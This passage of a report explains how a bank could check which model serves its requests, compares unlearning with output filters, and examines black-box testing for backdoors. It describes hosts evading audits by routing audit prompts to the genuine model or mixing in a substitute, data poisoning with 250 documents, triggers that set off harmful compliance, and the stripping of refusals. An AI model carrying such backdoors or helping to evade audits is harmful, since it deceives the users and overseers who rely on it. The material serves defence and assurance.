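where $P$ stands for answers from the reference and $Q$ for answers from the service. If both run the same model, answers from different sources agree as often as answers from the same source, and the gap is zero apart from chance. To allow for chance, Gao and colleagues calculate the gap many times between two samples from the reference itself. In their simulations, they flag a service whose gap is larger than 95 per cent of these.

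In simulations with 25 prompts and an average of ten answers per prompt, the test detected altered models with a median probability of 77.4 per cent. The alterations included quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer digits to save memory, and watermarking, which hides a statistical pattern in the text. The test was also more likely than not to detect a short round of fine-tuning.

Gao and colleagues then audited 31 endpoints at which nine companies sold access to Llama models in the summer of 2024. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Eleven endpoints gave outputs that differed from those of the weights Meta had released. The outputs of Perplexity's Llama 3 8B were about as far from those of Meta's version as GPT-3.5 Turbo's were. Perplexity may still have been running Llama 3 8B, because its answers were also less varied than they should have been, which a different sampling setting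 could explain. Liang, a co-author, co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints passed every test. Gao and colleagues disclose this and say that the company had no part in the work.

Cai and colleagues then tested a host that tries to avoid detection by mixing answers from an original Llama model with answers from its 8-bit version. When the 8-bit version supplied only a fifth of the answers, the test flagged the service no more often than it would flag an honest one. On smaller models, the test rarely caught the 8-bit version even when that version gave every answer, a much worse result than Gao and colleagues had reported. Classifiers trained to recognise a model's style did no better than chance at separating original from quantised models, although the same kind of classifier can tell different models apart about 98 per cent of the time.

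Detecting a completely different model is the easier problem, and audits for it have become much cheaper in 2026. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that sends a service five simple questions, such as a request to pick a random number, 50 times each. Models pick some numbers more often than others, and the pattern differs from model to model. The test compares how often each answer appears with a stored record of 5,000 answers from the genuine model. The benchmark covered 16 models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol. For the four models in the cost study, an audit cost between 0.3 and 4.8 cents and was right more than 99.5 per cent of the time.

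Those figures assume that the service uses the same settings as the reference. When Miao and colleagues made large changes to the settings or instructions, GPT-6 Sol failed every audit, although it was still the model answering. Some minor changes also caused frequent failures. A failed audit therefore shows that something has changed, but not necessarily the weights.

Passing a test is also weak evidence that the claimed model is answering. *Real Money, Fake Models* also reports a trial on six endpoints whose models were known. Gao and colleagues' test missed 19 per cent of the substitutions and wrongly flagged 5 per cent of the honest cases. LLMmap, which is designed to identify a model from its answers to selected questions, missed 5 per cent and wrongly flagged 3 per cent.

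### Why the same weights can give different answers

In a simpler test, Cai and colleagues switched off the randomness and checked whether a commercial service gave the same answers as their own copy of the model. Across two open-weight models and 100 questions, they never got an exact match.

The cause is rounding. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100, it gets 100.4 and rounds to 100, and the second addition gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8 and rounds to 101. Different chips and serving programs add numbers in different orders, and the order can also depend on how many other requests the machine is handling. When two words are almost equally likely to come next, a tiny difference can change which one is chosen, and every later word is then based on different text.

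Quantisation creates the opposite problem, because it changes the file but hardly affects the answers. Storing each weight in one byte rather than two cuts the file size in half and changes the hash. Yet in Cai and colleagues' tests, the 8-bit version of Llama 3 70B scored 77.8 per cent on a broad test of knowledge, against 78.2 for the original.

Sensitive tests therefore flag services that most people would call honest. Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, compared companies that host the same model and flagged 14 of 15 pairs. They attribute the differences to quantisation and to the low-level programs that do the arithmetic. Whether these count as false alarms depends on what the customer agreed to buy. Gao and colleagues accept either 32-bit or 16-bit arithmetic as genuine. *Token Arena* (2026), a benchmark of hosted models, penalises undisclosed differences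 but not quantisation that a host discloses in the product's name. The bank's contract would have to specify which changes it accepts before the bank could act on a test result.

### How many answers does a test need?

Suppose that a host sends most requests to the approved model and a small share to a substitute. Let $P$ be the distribution of the approved model's answers, $R$ the substitute's, and $\pi$ the substitute's share. The bank receives the mixture

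$$Q = (1-\pi)P + \pi R.$$

The distance $d$ between two distributions is the largest difference in the probability they give to any set of answers. Mixing multiplies this distance by the substitute's share of requests, $\pi$, so $d(P,Q) = \pi\, d(P,R)$. If the substitute differs from the approved model by 0.1 and serves a tenth of the requests, the bank has to detect a distance of only 0.01.

To turn this into a number of samples, take a question with two possible answers, heads and tails. The approved model says heads 50 per cent of the time and the substitute 60 per cent, so the mixture says heads 51 per cent of the time. In $n$ answers, chance alone moves the observed share of heads by about $0.5/\sqrt{n}$, its standard error. For the real shift to be twice that size, the bank needs $n = 1/d^2$ answers:

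| Substitute's share of requests | Shift in the share of heads | Answers needed |
|---|---|---|
| All | 10 points | 100 |
| Half | 5 points | 400 |
| One tenth | 1 point | 10,000 |
| One hundredth | 0.1 points | 1,000,000 |

A shift of two standard errors is still fairly easy to miss. If the bank accepts a 5 per cent risk of accusing an honest host, a test of 10,000 answers would detect the substitute about 64 per cent of the time. Raising that to 95 per cent would take about 27,000 answers.

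The calculation assumes that answers are independent, that the host picks requests for the substitute at random and at a constant rate, and that the bank knows exactly how often the approved model says heads. It also assumes that no single answer reveals the substitute. If a tenth of the substitute's answers were ones that the approved model never gives, the distance $d$ would still be 0.1, but one such answer would be enough to reveal the substitute, and 300 requests would have a 95 per cent chance of producing one. Zhang, Zhang and Qin find that, when such answers exist, the number of requests an audit needs grows roughly in proportion to $1/\pi$ instead of $1/\pi^2$.

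At the prices that Miao and colleagues report, 27,000 short answers would cost only between about 30 cents and five dollars. The larger problem is that a test that can detect a shift of one percentage point can also detect a harmless change of settings or chips, and collecting more answers makes these false alarms more likely.

The host may also recognise the audit. *Ventor-QTest* points out that a host can defeat any fixed public list of questions by checking each request against the list and sending matches to the genuine model. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) addresses this by generating new everyday questions for each audit. A proxy can make the audit harder to spot by mixing the questions with the staff's ordinary requests and sending them through the same accounts. However, a host could still train a substitute to imitate the approved model's most common answers.

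### Proving the calculation

A cryptographic proof of inference removes the need for statistics. The host publishes a commitment to the weights, a short value that binds it to those weights much as a hash would. The host can then supply a proof with each answer that the committed weights produced it from the given prompt. If the proof is zero-knowledge, the verifier learns nothing else about the weights.

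It may seem odd that anyone could check a calculation without repeating it. Most of a language model's work consists of multiplying large tables of numbers, called matrices. Suppose a server says that $AB = C$, where each matrix has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns. Recalculating $AB$ in the usual way takes a billion multiplications. The verifier can instead choose a random list of numbers $r$ and check whether

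$$A(Br) = Cr,$$

which takes three million. If $C$ is wrong anywhere, the two sides almost certainly differ. Proof systems for language models extend this idea to the whole calculation, and the commitment lets a verifier check it without holding the weights.

Proving time has fallen quickly. *DiFR* (2025) cites a system that needed about 2,646 seconds to prove each token from a model with 7 billion weights. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proves 4,096 tokens from a model with 32 billion weights in 92.5 seconds on one graphics chip, or about 0.02 seconds per token. Proving the tokens still takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing them. The proof costs about 6.4 cents, takes up 135 megabytes, and takes 19 seconds to check on one processor core.

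Sable is not zero-knowledge, so it suits open-weight models. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 such proofs could reveal a closed model's weights. He also describes FlashProve, an Anthropic system that hides the weights and handles a much larger model. When it proves 24 stretches of 1,024 tokens together, it averages about nine seconds per stretch, with proofs of about 19 megabytes. By default, however, each FlashProve proof checks a single token, whereas a Sable proof covers the whole reply. These comparisons come from the developer of a competing system.

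The bank now has to trust only the cryptography and the software that implements it, not the host or a chip manufacturer. The main drawback is that a proof needs exact arithmetic, so Solberg replaces the ordinary model with a version that uses only whole numbers, and the host has to serve that version. On one set of texts, the whole-number version's most likely next token matched the original's at 86 per cent of positions. For two other models, the whole-number versions scored within two percentage points of the originals on standard tests of knowledge and arithmetic. The bank would still have to evaluate the whole-number version, because it gives the answers.

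If the host signs each answer, the proxy can later demand proofs of a random sample instead of every answer. A host that used a substitute model for a tenth of requests would be unable to prove about one in ten of the sampled answers, leaving aside short answers on which both models happen to agree. Twenty-nine demands would expose it with 95 per cent probability and cost under two dollars at Solberg's price. The statistical test needed 27,000 answers for the same confidence and might still not have distinguished a substitute from a change of settings.

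Some schemes reduce computation by applying the same spot-checking within a single calculation. In *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), the host records intermediate results, and the client recomputes selected blocks of the model inside trusted hardware. This avoids generating a full proof, but the client has to trust that hardware and needs access to the weights inside it.

### Which methods are open to which bank?

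| Who runs the model | Hash and signature | Attestation | Comparison of answers | Proof of inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bank itself | Checks the file directly | Protects against the bank's own administrators | Useful as an alarm | Rarely worth the cost |
| A host, with open weights | Supplies the correct hash to look for | Strong, if the host offers it | The bank can run its own reference copy | Need not hide the weights |
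| The provider of a closed model | Usually unavailable | Shows that the file is unchanged, or is the one an evaluator tested | Only against the service's earlier answers | Has to be zero-knowledge |
| A reseller of a closed model | Usually unavailable | Works if the provider's machines attest directly to the bank | Against the provider's own service | Works if the provider supplies the proofs |

Our bank is in the easiest position because it can check the files directly. If a bank rents a closed model from a provider that offers neither attestation nor proofs, it can rely only on the provider's word and any changes it detects in the answers.

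### A genuine file can hold a harmful model

All four methods can work as intended and still pass a model with a backdoor, because they compare the running model with an approved one and do not examine what the approved model does. Suppose an engineer at the bank's supplier builds a backdoor into the model before the supplier signs it. The hashes would match, the signature would be valid, and the chip would correctly attest that the server loaded the file. The answers would match those of the reference copy, which has the same backdoor, and a proof would confirm that the committed weights produced them.

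A signed file may not work. *Broken on Arrival* (2026) studies quantised models in public registries that do not function. It also cites research showing that an attacker can prepare weights that behave well at full precision but maliciously once quantised. If the bank signed the quantised copy, it would pass every identity check, which is another reason for the release gate to require a fresh test.

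## Can a boundary control replace a change to what the model has learned?

Suppose the bank has established which file is producing the assistant's answers, and the assistant then quotes a sentence from a real customer's letter. In the letter, a widow disputes her late husband's mortgage. The supplier's filter missed it, so it ended up in the fine-tuning data. The widow has since closed her account, and she asks the bank to erase everything it holds about her.

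The bank can use suppression, with its proxy blocking answers about her. It can ask the supplier to attempt unlearning, which alters the weights. Or the supplier can repeat the fine-tuning from the open-weight model without the letter. The proxy rule would take an afternoon to set up and leave the model unchanged, so the bank wants to know whether it is enough.

### What each method changes

Let $d$ be the letter, $D$ the supplier's data, $W_0$ the open-weight model and $T$ the fine-tuning procedure.

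| Method | What produces the next answer |
|---|---|
| Suppression | $g(f_W(x))$, where $g$ is a filter and $W$ still reflects $d$ |
| Unlearning | $f_{W'}(x)$, where $W' = U(W, d)$ should be close to $T(W_0, D \setminus \{d\})$ |
| Retraining | $f_{W''}(x)$, where $W'' = T(W_0, D \setminus \{d\})$ |

Only retraining guarantees that the letter has no influence on the weights, and only if the supplier finds every copy of it in $D$. Here that means repeating only the fine-tuning, which is a small job, because the letter came in at that stage. If it had been in the first company's data, somebody would have to repeat the original training run, which may have cost millions.

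*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024), written by more than thirty computer scientists and lawyers, explains why the cheaper methods are not equivalent. A database administrator can find the widow's row and delete it, but nobody can do the same with a model, because no particular set of weights holds the letter. A developer can plan for deletions, for instance by training separate components on separate slices of the data and later retraining only the affected one. However, the developer has to choose this technique before training starts, and it is expensive for generative models as large as today's. Methods that adjust finished weights and come with a mathematical guarantee mostly apply to simpler kinds of model.

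According to Bogen and colleagues, the remaining methods are mostly suppression, even when they are called unlearning. Further training can make a model less likely to repeat the letter, but this doesn't show that the letter is gone from the weights. A change to the weights can therefore hide material much as a filter does.

Retraining has the opposite weakness, because it removes the data's influence from the weights but doesn't control the model's answers. A model that has never seen a certain phone number can still produce it, since it has learned what phone numbers look like. CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences, can still draw something very like Mickey Mouse, apparently because people had shared their own photographs of him. A retrained assistant might also guess correctly that the widow is in financial difficulty if an adviser describes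 her circumstances and the model has learned from similar customers.

### Filters on tests of unlearning

A perfect filter and a perfect deletion look the same to users who can only send requests and read answers. In *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs*, Thaker, Maurya and colleagues (2024) tested simple prompts and filters on three benchmarks that other researchers had built mainly to test changes to the weights.

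One benchmark has 300 questions about the Harry Potter books, and GPT-4 scores each answer for familiarity with them. Thaker and colleagues began each prompt with an instruction to answer as if the model had never known the books. This halved the score of a small Llama 2 model, though a short round of fine-tuning lowered it further. Larger models followed the instruction more closely, and GPT-4 with the instruction scored lower than even the fine-tuned Llama. But the instruction also cut the small model's accuracy on HellaSwag, a common-sense test unrelated to Harry Potter, from 58 to 19 per cent, while fine-tuning lowered it only to 56.

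TOFU, the next benchmark, is closer to the widow's case. It consists of 4,000 questions and answers about invented authors, all of which the model has memorised. The task is to make the model forget some authors and keep the rest. The instruction had no effect here, so Thaker and colleagues filtered the answers instead. With 20 authors to forget, GPT-4 as a filter blocked 92 per cent of the answers about them, and the model still answered 99.5 per cent of the other questions correctly. A small Llama model used as the filter blocked about as many of the answers about those authors but let through only 21 per cent of the others. A plain search for the authors' names blocked as many as GPT-4 did, without blocking any answers about the other authors.

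The name search succeeds mostly because nearly every question in TOFU contains the name of exactly one author. It could miss a request from a trainee at the bank for an example of a complaint from a bereaved borrower, because the request doesn't name the widow and the answer may not name her either.

The third benchmark, WMDP, uses multiple-choice questions on knowledge that could help someone make weapons or launch cyberattacks. An output filter is useless here because the answer is a single letter. Instead, Thaker and colleagues had a small model judge whether each question would suit an ordinary college exam. If not, they told the main model to answer wrongly. They compared the results with those of RMU, an unlearning method that scrambles the model's internal activity on the unwanted subject. Random guessing would score 25 per cent.

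| | Unchanged model | RMU | Input filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology (lower is better) | 63.7 | 31.2 | 47.5 |
| Hazardous cybersecurity (lower is better) | 44.0 | 28.2 | 37.4 |
| Hazardous chemistry (lower is better) | 45.8 | 45.8 | 35.3 |
| Ordinary virology (higher is better) | 52.4 | 25.9 | 48.2 |
| All ordinary subjects (higher is better) | 58.1 | 57.1 | 56.6 |

RMU removed far more of the hazardous biology than the filter did, but it also removed nearly all of the model's ordinary virology, which the filter damaged less.

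In these tests, Thaker and colleagues assumed that users reach the model only through an API, ask ordinary questions and never try to trick it. They did not test what someone could recover from the weights, which is a test a filter would fail. They also expect filters to become slower and less reliable as the list of things to forget grows. They conclude that researchers should compare any unlearning method with a simple filter, because passing a benchmark that a filter can also pass is no evidence that anything has been removed from the weights. Later work such as *GUARD* (2025), which also acts while the model is generating its answer, includes output filtering among its comparisons.

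If a model is available only through an API, they suggest that its provider use a prompt to hide the material until the provider can change the weights. The bank could use its proxy the same way while the supplier repeats the fine-tuning.

### Whether unlearned material returns

If the supplier alters the weights instead of repeating the fine-tuning, the bank needs the alteration to last. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested circuit breaking, one of the strongest methods for suppressing knowledge in a trained model. Circuit breaking trains the model to disrupt its own internal activity when a forbidden subject comes up. The protection quickly stopped working after further fine-tuning on Wikipedia text unrelated to the suppressed biology.

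That result matters more to the bank than any attack. Its supplier will probably fine-tune the assistant again, to add a new product or correct a mistake. If an earlier alteration had only hidden the widow's letter, a routine update might bring it back. The release gate would catch this only if its tests included questions about the letter.

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) reviews this research and concludes that a capability is extremely hard to remove once a model has it. One explanation, which O'Brien and colleagues quote from earlier work, is that fine-tuning usually makes only a shallow change and leaves the model's underlying capabilities in place. If a user pastes part of the forgotten material into the prompt, the model may also fill in much of the rest from its general knowledge.

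Boundary controls also leak. In January 2026, researchers at Stanford reported that they had extracted long passages of copyrighted books from commercial chatbots, including some with safeguards against such extraction. So neither a filter nor an adjustment to finished weights justifies a promise that the assistant will never repeat the letter. Repeating the fine-tuning at least supports the narrower claim that the new version was made without the letter.

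### Copyright, erasure and orders to delete

Whether suppressing outputs satisfies the law depends on what the violation was. A filter can block an unlawful answer, but if the weights themselves count as an unlawful copy, the filter does not remove that copy.

Two courts ruled within a week of each other on whether a model's weights contain a copy of copyrighted work, and they disagreed. On 11 November 2025, the Munich Regional Court ruled against OpenAI in a case brought by GEMA, the German music-rights society, over the lyrics of nine songs. Simple prompts had made ChatGPT repeat the lyrics almost word for word. The court held that the models had memorised the lyrics and that this was itself a reproduction under copyright law. It also held OpenAI liable for the answers. A filter could have blocked the answers, but the finding about the weights would still apply. A filter would also have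 made that finding harder to reach, because the court inferred from ChatGPT's answers that the lyrics were in the weights.

A week earlier, on 4 November, the High Court in London had rejected Getty Images' main remaining copyright claim against Stability AI, the developer of the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty argued that the model was an infringing copy that Stability had brought into the country. The judge found that the model was not a copy of Getty's photographs because its weights did not store or reproduce them. Both were first-instance judgments, and the London judge later allowed Getty to appeal on this point. The facts also differed, since the German lyrics came out nearly verbatim.

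Getty had also complained about the generated pictures, but dropped that claim during the trial, partly because Stability had blocked the prompts that produced them. A boundary control therefore gave Getty what it wanted in that part of the dispute. The judge also found that some early versions had infringed Getty's trade marks by generating pictures with its watermarks, which a filter that recognised the watermarks could have caught. But people could download Stable Diffusion, and Stability's block did not apply to anyone who ran it on their own computer.

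Bogen and colleagues write that, in American copyright law, an answer substantially similar to a protected work is harder to defend than copying during training, which may count as fair use. This seems to favour filters, but nobody can reduce substantial similarity to a formula. A filter strict enough to catch every imitation of Spiderman would also block lawful parodies and other superheroes in red and blue.

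Erasure requests raise a similar question about where the personal data are. Article 17 of the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, gives people a right to have their data erased, with exceptions. Hamburg's data-protection authority argued in a 2024 discussion paper that language models do not store personal data, so a request can concern a system's inputs and outputs but not the model itself. On that view, the widow might be able to demand little more than a filter and the deletion of the letter from the supplier's files. The European Data Protection Board, which represents all the national authorities, was stricter in December 2024. It said that a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if the chance of getting those data out is insignificant, which must be assessed case by case. It added that an authority could order a developer to erase unlawfully processed training data or, where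 proportionate, the model itself.

Suppression has a legal precedent. In 2019, the EU's Court of Justice required Google to keep certain results out of searches in member states, and Bogen and colleagues point out that the ruling did not necessarily require Google to delete the underlying information. The comparison with a language model is imperfect, because a search engine's operator can find the entry it has to hide. A filter would also make the bank keep some of the widow's details in order to comply with a request to erase them, because the proxy needs her name and perhaps her address to block answers about her.

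Some regulators go further and order a company to delete a model, a remedy known as algorithmic disgorgement. In 2021, the US Federal Trade Commission required Everalbum, which ran a photo-storage app, to delete the facial-recognition models and algorithms it had developed from users' photographs. The Commission had accused it of misleading users about facial recognition and what happened to their pictures when they closed their accounts. A filter could not have remedied this, because the company would have kept what it had built from the photographs.

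The widow's complaint could fall into any of these groups. The proxy rule resolves it if she objects to seeing her words in a draft. But if she objects that the supplier used her letter without permission, the bank needs the letter removed from the files and probably needs a new version of the model.

### Which controls survive fine-tuning and relocation?

XSOC Corp draws a much broader conclusion from the weakness of changes to weights. It argues in a submission to the Financial Stability Board that any safety behaviour trained into a model is "non-durable", and that a bank should not buy an open-weight model for important work without controls outside the model. XSOC has a commercial interest in this conclusion, because it sells a gateway that provides such controls.

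Anyone who holds the weights can remove trained refusals, and research shows that doing so is cheap and does little harm to the model's abilities. The argument is that a bank therefore cannot rely on the refusals, and that lasting controls must be outside the model, where changes to the weights do not affect them. In a paper accompanying the submission, XSOC's chief executive, Richard Blech, goes further and says that trust should not depend on the weights at all.

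The submission is right about refusals, so the bank should ask every supplier whether the behaviour it is paying for is in the weights or enforced by something outside them. But the evidence is about removing a behaviour that training had added. It doesn't show that supplying knowledge the model never acquired is as easy. An outside control also can't make up for every weakness in the weights; for example, a gateway won't make the assistant good at arithmetic if it calculates mortgage payments badly.

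More basically, an outside control is absent wherever the weights run without it. XSOC presents easy installation as an advantage, since a customer only has to change one setting to point its software at the gateway. Someone could change the setting back just as easily, unless the network blocks the direct route. And someone who copies the weights to another machine can run them there without the gateway.

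| | Somebody fine-tunes the weights | Somebody runs the weights elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Control in the weights, such as a trained refusal | May disappear, sometimes by accident | Goes with the weights |
| Control outside the weights, such as a proxy's rule | Stays in force | Is absent |

Ansari's ratings, described earlier, fit the fine-tuning column. Ansari also treats models that people run on their own hardware as outside what commercial providers' controls can cover.

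The bank's choice depends on whom it is worried about. If the supplier's next update weakens a trained refusal, as it may, the proxy's rule will still apply. If an analyst copies the assistant to a laptop, the proxy no longer applies, but the model keeps its trained refusals, which may well be enough to prevent an innocent mistake. A thief can copy the weights and then fine-tune the refusals away, so neither control in the table helps, and the bank's best protection is to prevent the copying.

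XSOC itself says no single control catches every attack and recommends using several independent ones. That advice is sounder than the claim that trust should not depend on the weights at all.

### Leaving the material out of the training data

Someone who steals a model can remove its refusals, but would have to teach it anything it had never learned. O'Brien and colleagues tested how much protection this missing knowledge gives. They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights each from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text. They used all the data for one model, and for others they first removed documents related to dangerous biology.

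The filtering started with a list of suspicious terms that a language model had drawn from about 24,000 scientific documents. Any training document with at least two of these terms was a candidate for removal. The stricter filter removed every candidate, about 8 per cent of the documents in the main phase of training. A milder version used a small classifier to check the candidates in the last phase and put back those it classified as harmless. Running the classifier took less than 1 per cent of the computing power used for training.

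A model with no knowledge of the subject could score 46 per cent on the standard multiple-choice test, nearly twice as much as by guessing, if it always picked the longest answer. So O'Brien and colleagues dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a version in which the model never saw the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, and they showed no apparent loss of general knowledge.

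The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of the material removed from their training data, over ten times as much as the models protected after training withstood. Fine-tuning on unrelated text had undone circuit breaking but did not affect the filtered models.

O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 300 million tokens is not much in absolute terms, and that somebody who can run a short fine-tuning job can usually run a longer one. They think getting good data would be harder, since the datasets and tests for the harmless stand-in they used cost its makers over $200,000 in total. They tested only fairly small models that had not been trained as chatbots, and other attacks might work better than theirs.

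The filtered models could also use the missing knowledge when it was in the prompt, and did well on 1,000 new questions when given the relevant scientific abstract. Adding circuit breaking largely prevented this, but no defence withstood fine-tuning combined with the abstracts. Training on deliberately false biology to strengthen the models' ignorance didn't help either, and often slightly improved their scores.

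Filtering also seems to work better for knowledge than for behaviour. Other researchers who removed toxic text from training data sometimes produced models that were easier to prompt into toxic output, perhaps because a model needs some exposure to abusive text to recognise and refuse it. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise facts come from a small share of documents, while rudeness or a willingness to help with anything can arise from almost any text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also states that filtering appears more effective for broad domains of knowledge than for narrow behaviours. The bank could reasonably ask for a model with no knowledge of its customers, but it should not rely on filtering to make the model polite.

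### Later work on filtering

Rathi and Radford removed individual words and phrases from the training data instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to preserve knowledge of related biology. An unfiltered model could match their largest filtered model, which had 1.8 billion weights, on medical text with about a 7,000th of the computing power. Removing whole documents was less effective, and an unfiltered model could match the result with about a 30th. The effect grew with model size. Contrary to the worry about abuse, the filtered models also learned to refuse medical questions better than an unfiltered model did.

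Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, added a penalty to training on filtered text. After every 50 ordinary steps, they took one step in the opposite direction on some of the removed medical documents, making the model worse at predicting them. They then measured how much medical text each model needed to match an unfiltered one. At about a billion weights, the model trained with the penalty needed 2.09 million tokens, compared with 0.10 million for filtering alone and 0.15 million for RMU applied after training. The penalty's advantage over filtering grew from threefold in their smallest model to twentyfold in this one.

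Two million tokens is twenty times as many as 0.10 million, but still only roughly 0.01 per cent of the tokens that model was trained on. The 0.10 million figure does not contradict the 300 million in *Deep Ignorance*, because the tests differ. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicts medical articles, which it can learn to do quickly, while O'Brien and colleagues tested it with questions about specific facts. It is unclear which measure better predicts what a determined person could do with a much larger model.

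*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) proposes confining unwanted knowledge to a known part of the model during training and then removing that part. So far the method is a proof of concept on small models, where the knowledge to remove was Spanish and biology from Wikipedia.

Whoever chooses the filter also decides what the model will not know. *Position* (2026) warns that alignment methods could serve censors, since developers can use the same techniques to remove historical events or political viewpoints. A keyword list is enough to remove a specific event. Users would have trouble noticing, because a model that never learned about the event would not refuse to discuss it. A proxy that blocks the same subject at least produces refusals that people can see and challenge.

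Some developers already filter personal data out of their training text. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing duplicate passages, which models are more likely to memorise, and scrubbing sensitive personal details from all the text used in the main training run. The report is the developer's own account and gives no measure of what the filters missed.

O'Brien and colleagues mention a way to combine filtering the training data with control at the boundary. A model trained on filtered data can still use material supplied at runtime, so a provider could keep sensitive knowledge in a separate database and open it only to trusted users. The same design would suit the bank. The supplier would fine-tune the assistant on letters with no real customers in them, and the assistant would fetch a customer's file when an adviser needed it, after the proxy had checked that the adviser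 was allowed to see it. The next time a customer asked for erasure, the bank could delete her file from the database without changing the weights.

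## Can testing from outside rule out hidden behaviour?

The bank could deal with the widow's letter because it knew what to look for. To check its fourth claim, that the model has no backdoor, it would have to search without knowing what the trigger is, what the model would do, or whether there is a backdoor at all. The easiest way to search is black-box testing, which uses only inputs and outputs, so the bank could run the tests through its own proxy.

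### What a million clean tests show

Suppose the assistant misbehaves on a share $p$ of requests, and the bank tests it on $n$ requests picked independently from the same kind of traffic. The chance that every test comes out clean is $(1-p)^n$. To find the highest failure rate that the tests have not ruled out, the bank sets this chance to 5 per cent and solves for $p$:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

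If the true rate were higher than $3/n$, a perfectly clean result would come up less than one time in twenty. For a bank whose staff send ten million requests a year, the numbers are:

| Clean tests | Highest failure rate not ruled out | Failures a year at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 30,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 3 in a million | 30 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 3 in a billion | 0.03 |

For ordinary mistakes, such as a misquoted interest rate, a million clean tests would be an excellent result. But the calculation assumes the bank recognises every failure. If its checks catch only one failure in ten, the bound rises to $30/n$. A program can check a quoted rate against the bank's list, but it will have trouble detecting advice that is slightly worse than it should be.

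The bound also applies only to requests like those tested, and a backdoor is designed to exploit this. Whoever knows the trigger decides when to use it, so a model that never failed in testing could fail on every request during a theft.

### Guessing the trigger

The bank could add random phrases to its tests in the hope of hitting the trigger. If the model's vocabulary has 100,000 tokens and the trigger is a particular sequence of three, there are $100{,}000^3 = 10^{15}$ possible sequences. A million random guesses would have a one-in-a-billion chance of including the trigger. At a million tests a second, trying them all would take about 32 years.

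Real backdoors can be less exact than this. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) reports that parts of a trigger or corrupted versions of it often worked too, and that in some models a single token from the trigger was enough. A tester could find the backdoor in those models by trying each of the 100,000 tokens once. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also reports that backdoored models gave harmful answers to trigger words other than the original ones.

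So $10^{15}$ overstates the difficulty of finding a carelessly built backdoor. It may understate the difficulty of finding one triggered by a situation, such as a customer complaining about a particular branch, because nobody can list every way of describing a situation. The tester also has to notice the backdoor's effect. A burst of insults is obvious, but an answer that leaves out one warning about early-repayment charges would probably go unnoticed.

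### A backdoor from 250 documents

The supplier could unknowingly deliver a model with a backdoor. In data poisoning, an attacker plants documents in the training data so that the model learns something its developer did not intend. Earlier research assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the data, which would be an impractical amount of text for a large model.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights. Larger models got more text, at roughly 20 tokens per weight in the standard runs. The team mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset. These documents taught the model to produce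 gibberish after a certain phrase and to write normally otherwise.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-weight model, the 250 poisoned documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training tokens. The team measured success by perplexity, a score for how unpredictable a text is. A rise of 50 after the trigger meant the text was noticeably damaged, and the rise exceeded 200 in all the models trained with 250 or 500 poisoned documents.

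An attacker would usually want something more useful than gibberish, so Souly and colleagues also ran smaller experiments with other behaviours. They taught one model to switch from English to German, and fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests only when the trigger followed them. Raising the amount of clean data in the Llama experiment from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference, and the number of poisoned examples again mattered most. Phrases similar to the trigger mostly failed to set off these backdoors, so the bank should not count on inexact triggers working as they did in Microsoft's tests.

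The team did not test whether a backdoor planted in the original training survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. Planting more complicated behaviour may take more poisoned documents, and all the models trained from scratch were small compared with today's leading models. The study is still good evidence that a huge dataset does not dilute a small amount of poison.

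It also shows that a spot check of the data would achieve little. Suppose that 250 poisoned letters are hidden among a million in the supplier's fine-tuning set. A reviewer who reads 1,000 letters at random has a 22 per cent chance of seeing at least one. For a 95 per cent chance, the reviewer would have to read about 12,000, and would still have to recognise the letter as poisoned.

### Poisoned data and dishonest trainers

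How hard a backdoor is to find depends partly on who planted it. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a dishonest trainer can give any classifier a backdoor that no efficient black-box test will find. Under the same assumptions, the trainer can give certain simple kinds of model a backdoor that stays undetectable even to someone who has the weights and the training data. This second result does not cover language models like the bank's, but it rules out any general promise that access to the weights is enough to find a backdoor.

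An outsider who can only poison the data has less power. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers backdoors that enter a model only through the labels on poisoned examples, which mark each example as a trigger or not. The model has to learn the trigger rule from those examples, so anyone else with the same number of labelled examples could run the same training and learn it too. If the rule were too hard for a defender to learn this way, the model could not learn it either, and the attack would fail.

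Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights fitted this reasoning. When the secret rule was easy to learn, the attacker's success and the defender's rose together, and when it was hard, both stayed at chance. But the argument assumes the defender already has examples of the trigger, and the bank has none. Kaneko says that obtaining them is a separate problem, which an attacker can make difficult by keeping the trigger rare. The result would help the bank most after an incident, when it might have collected requests that had set off the backdoor. It does not protect against a supplier who changes the weights directly.

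### What more access adds

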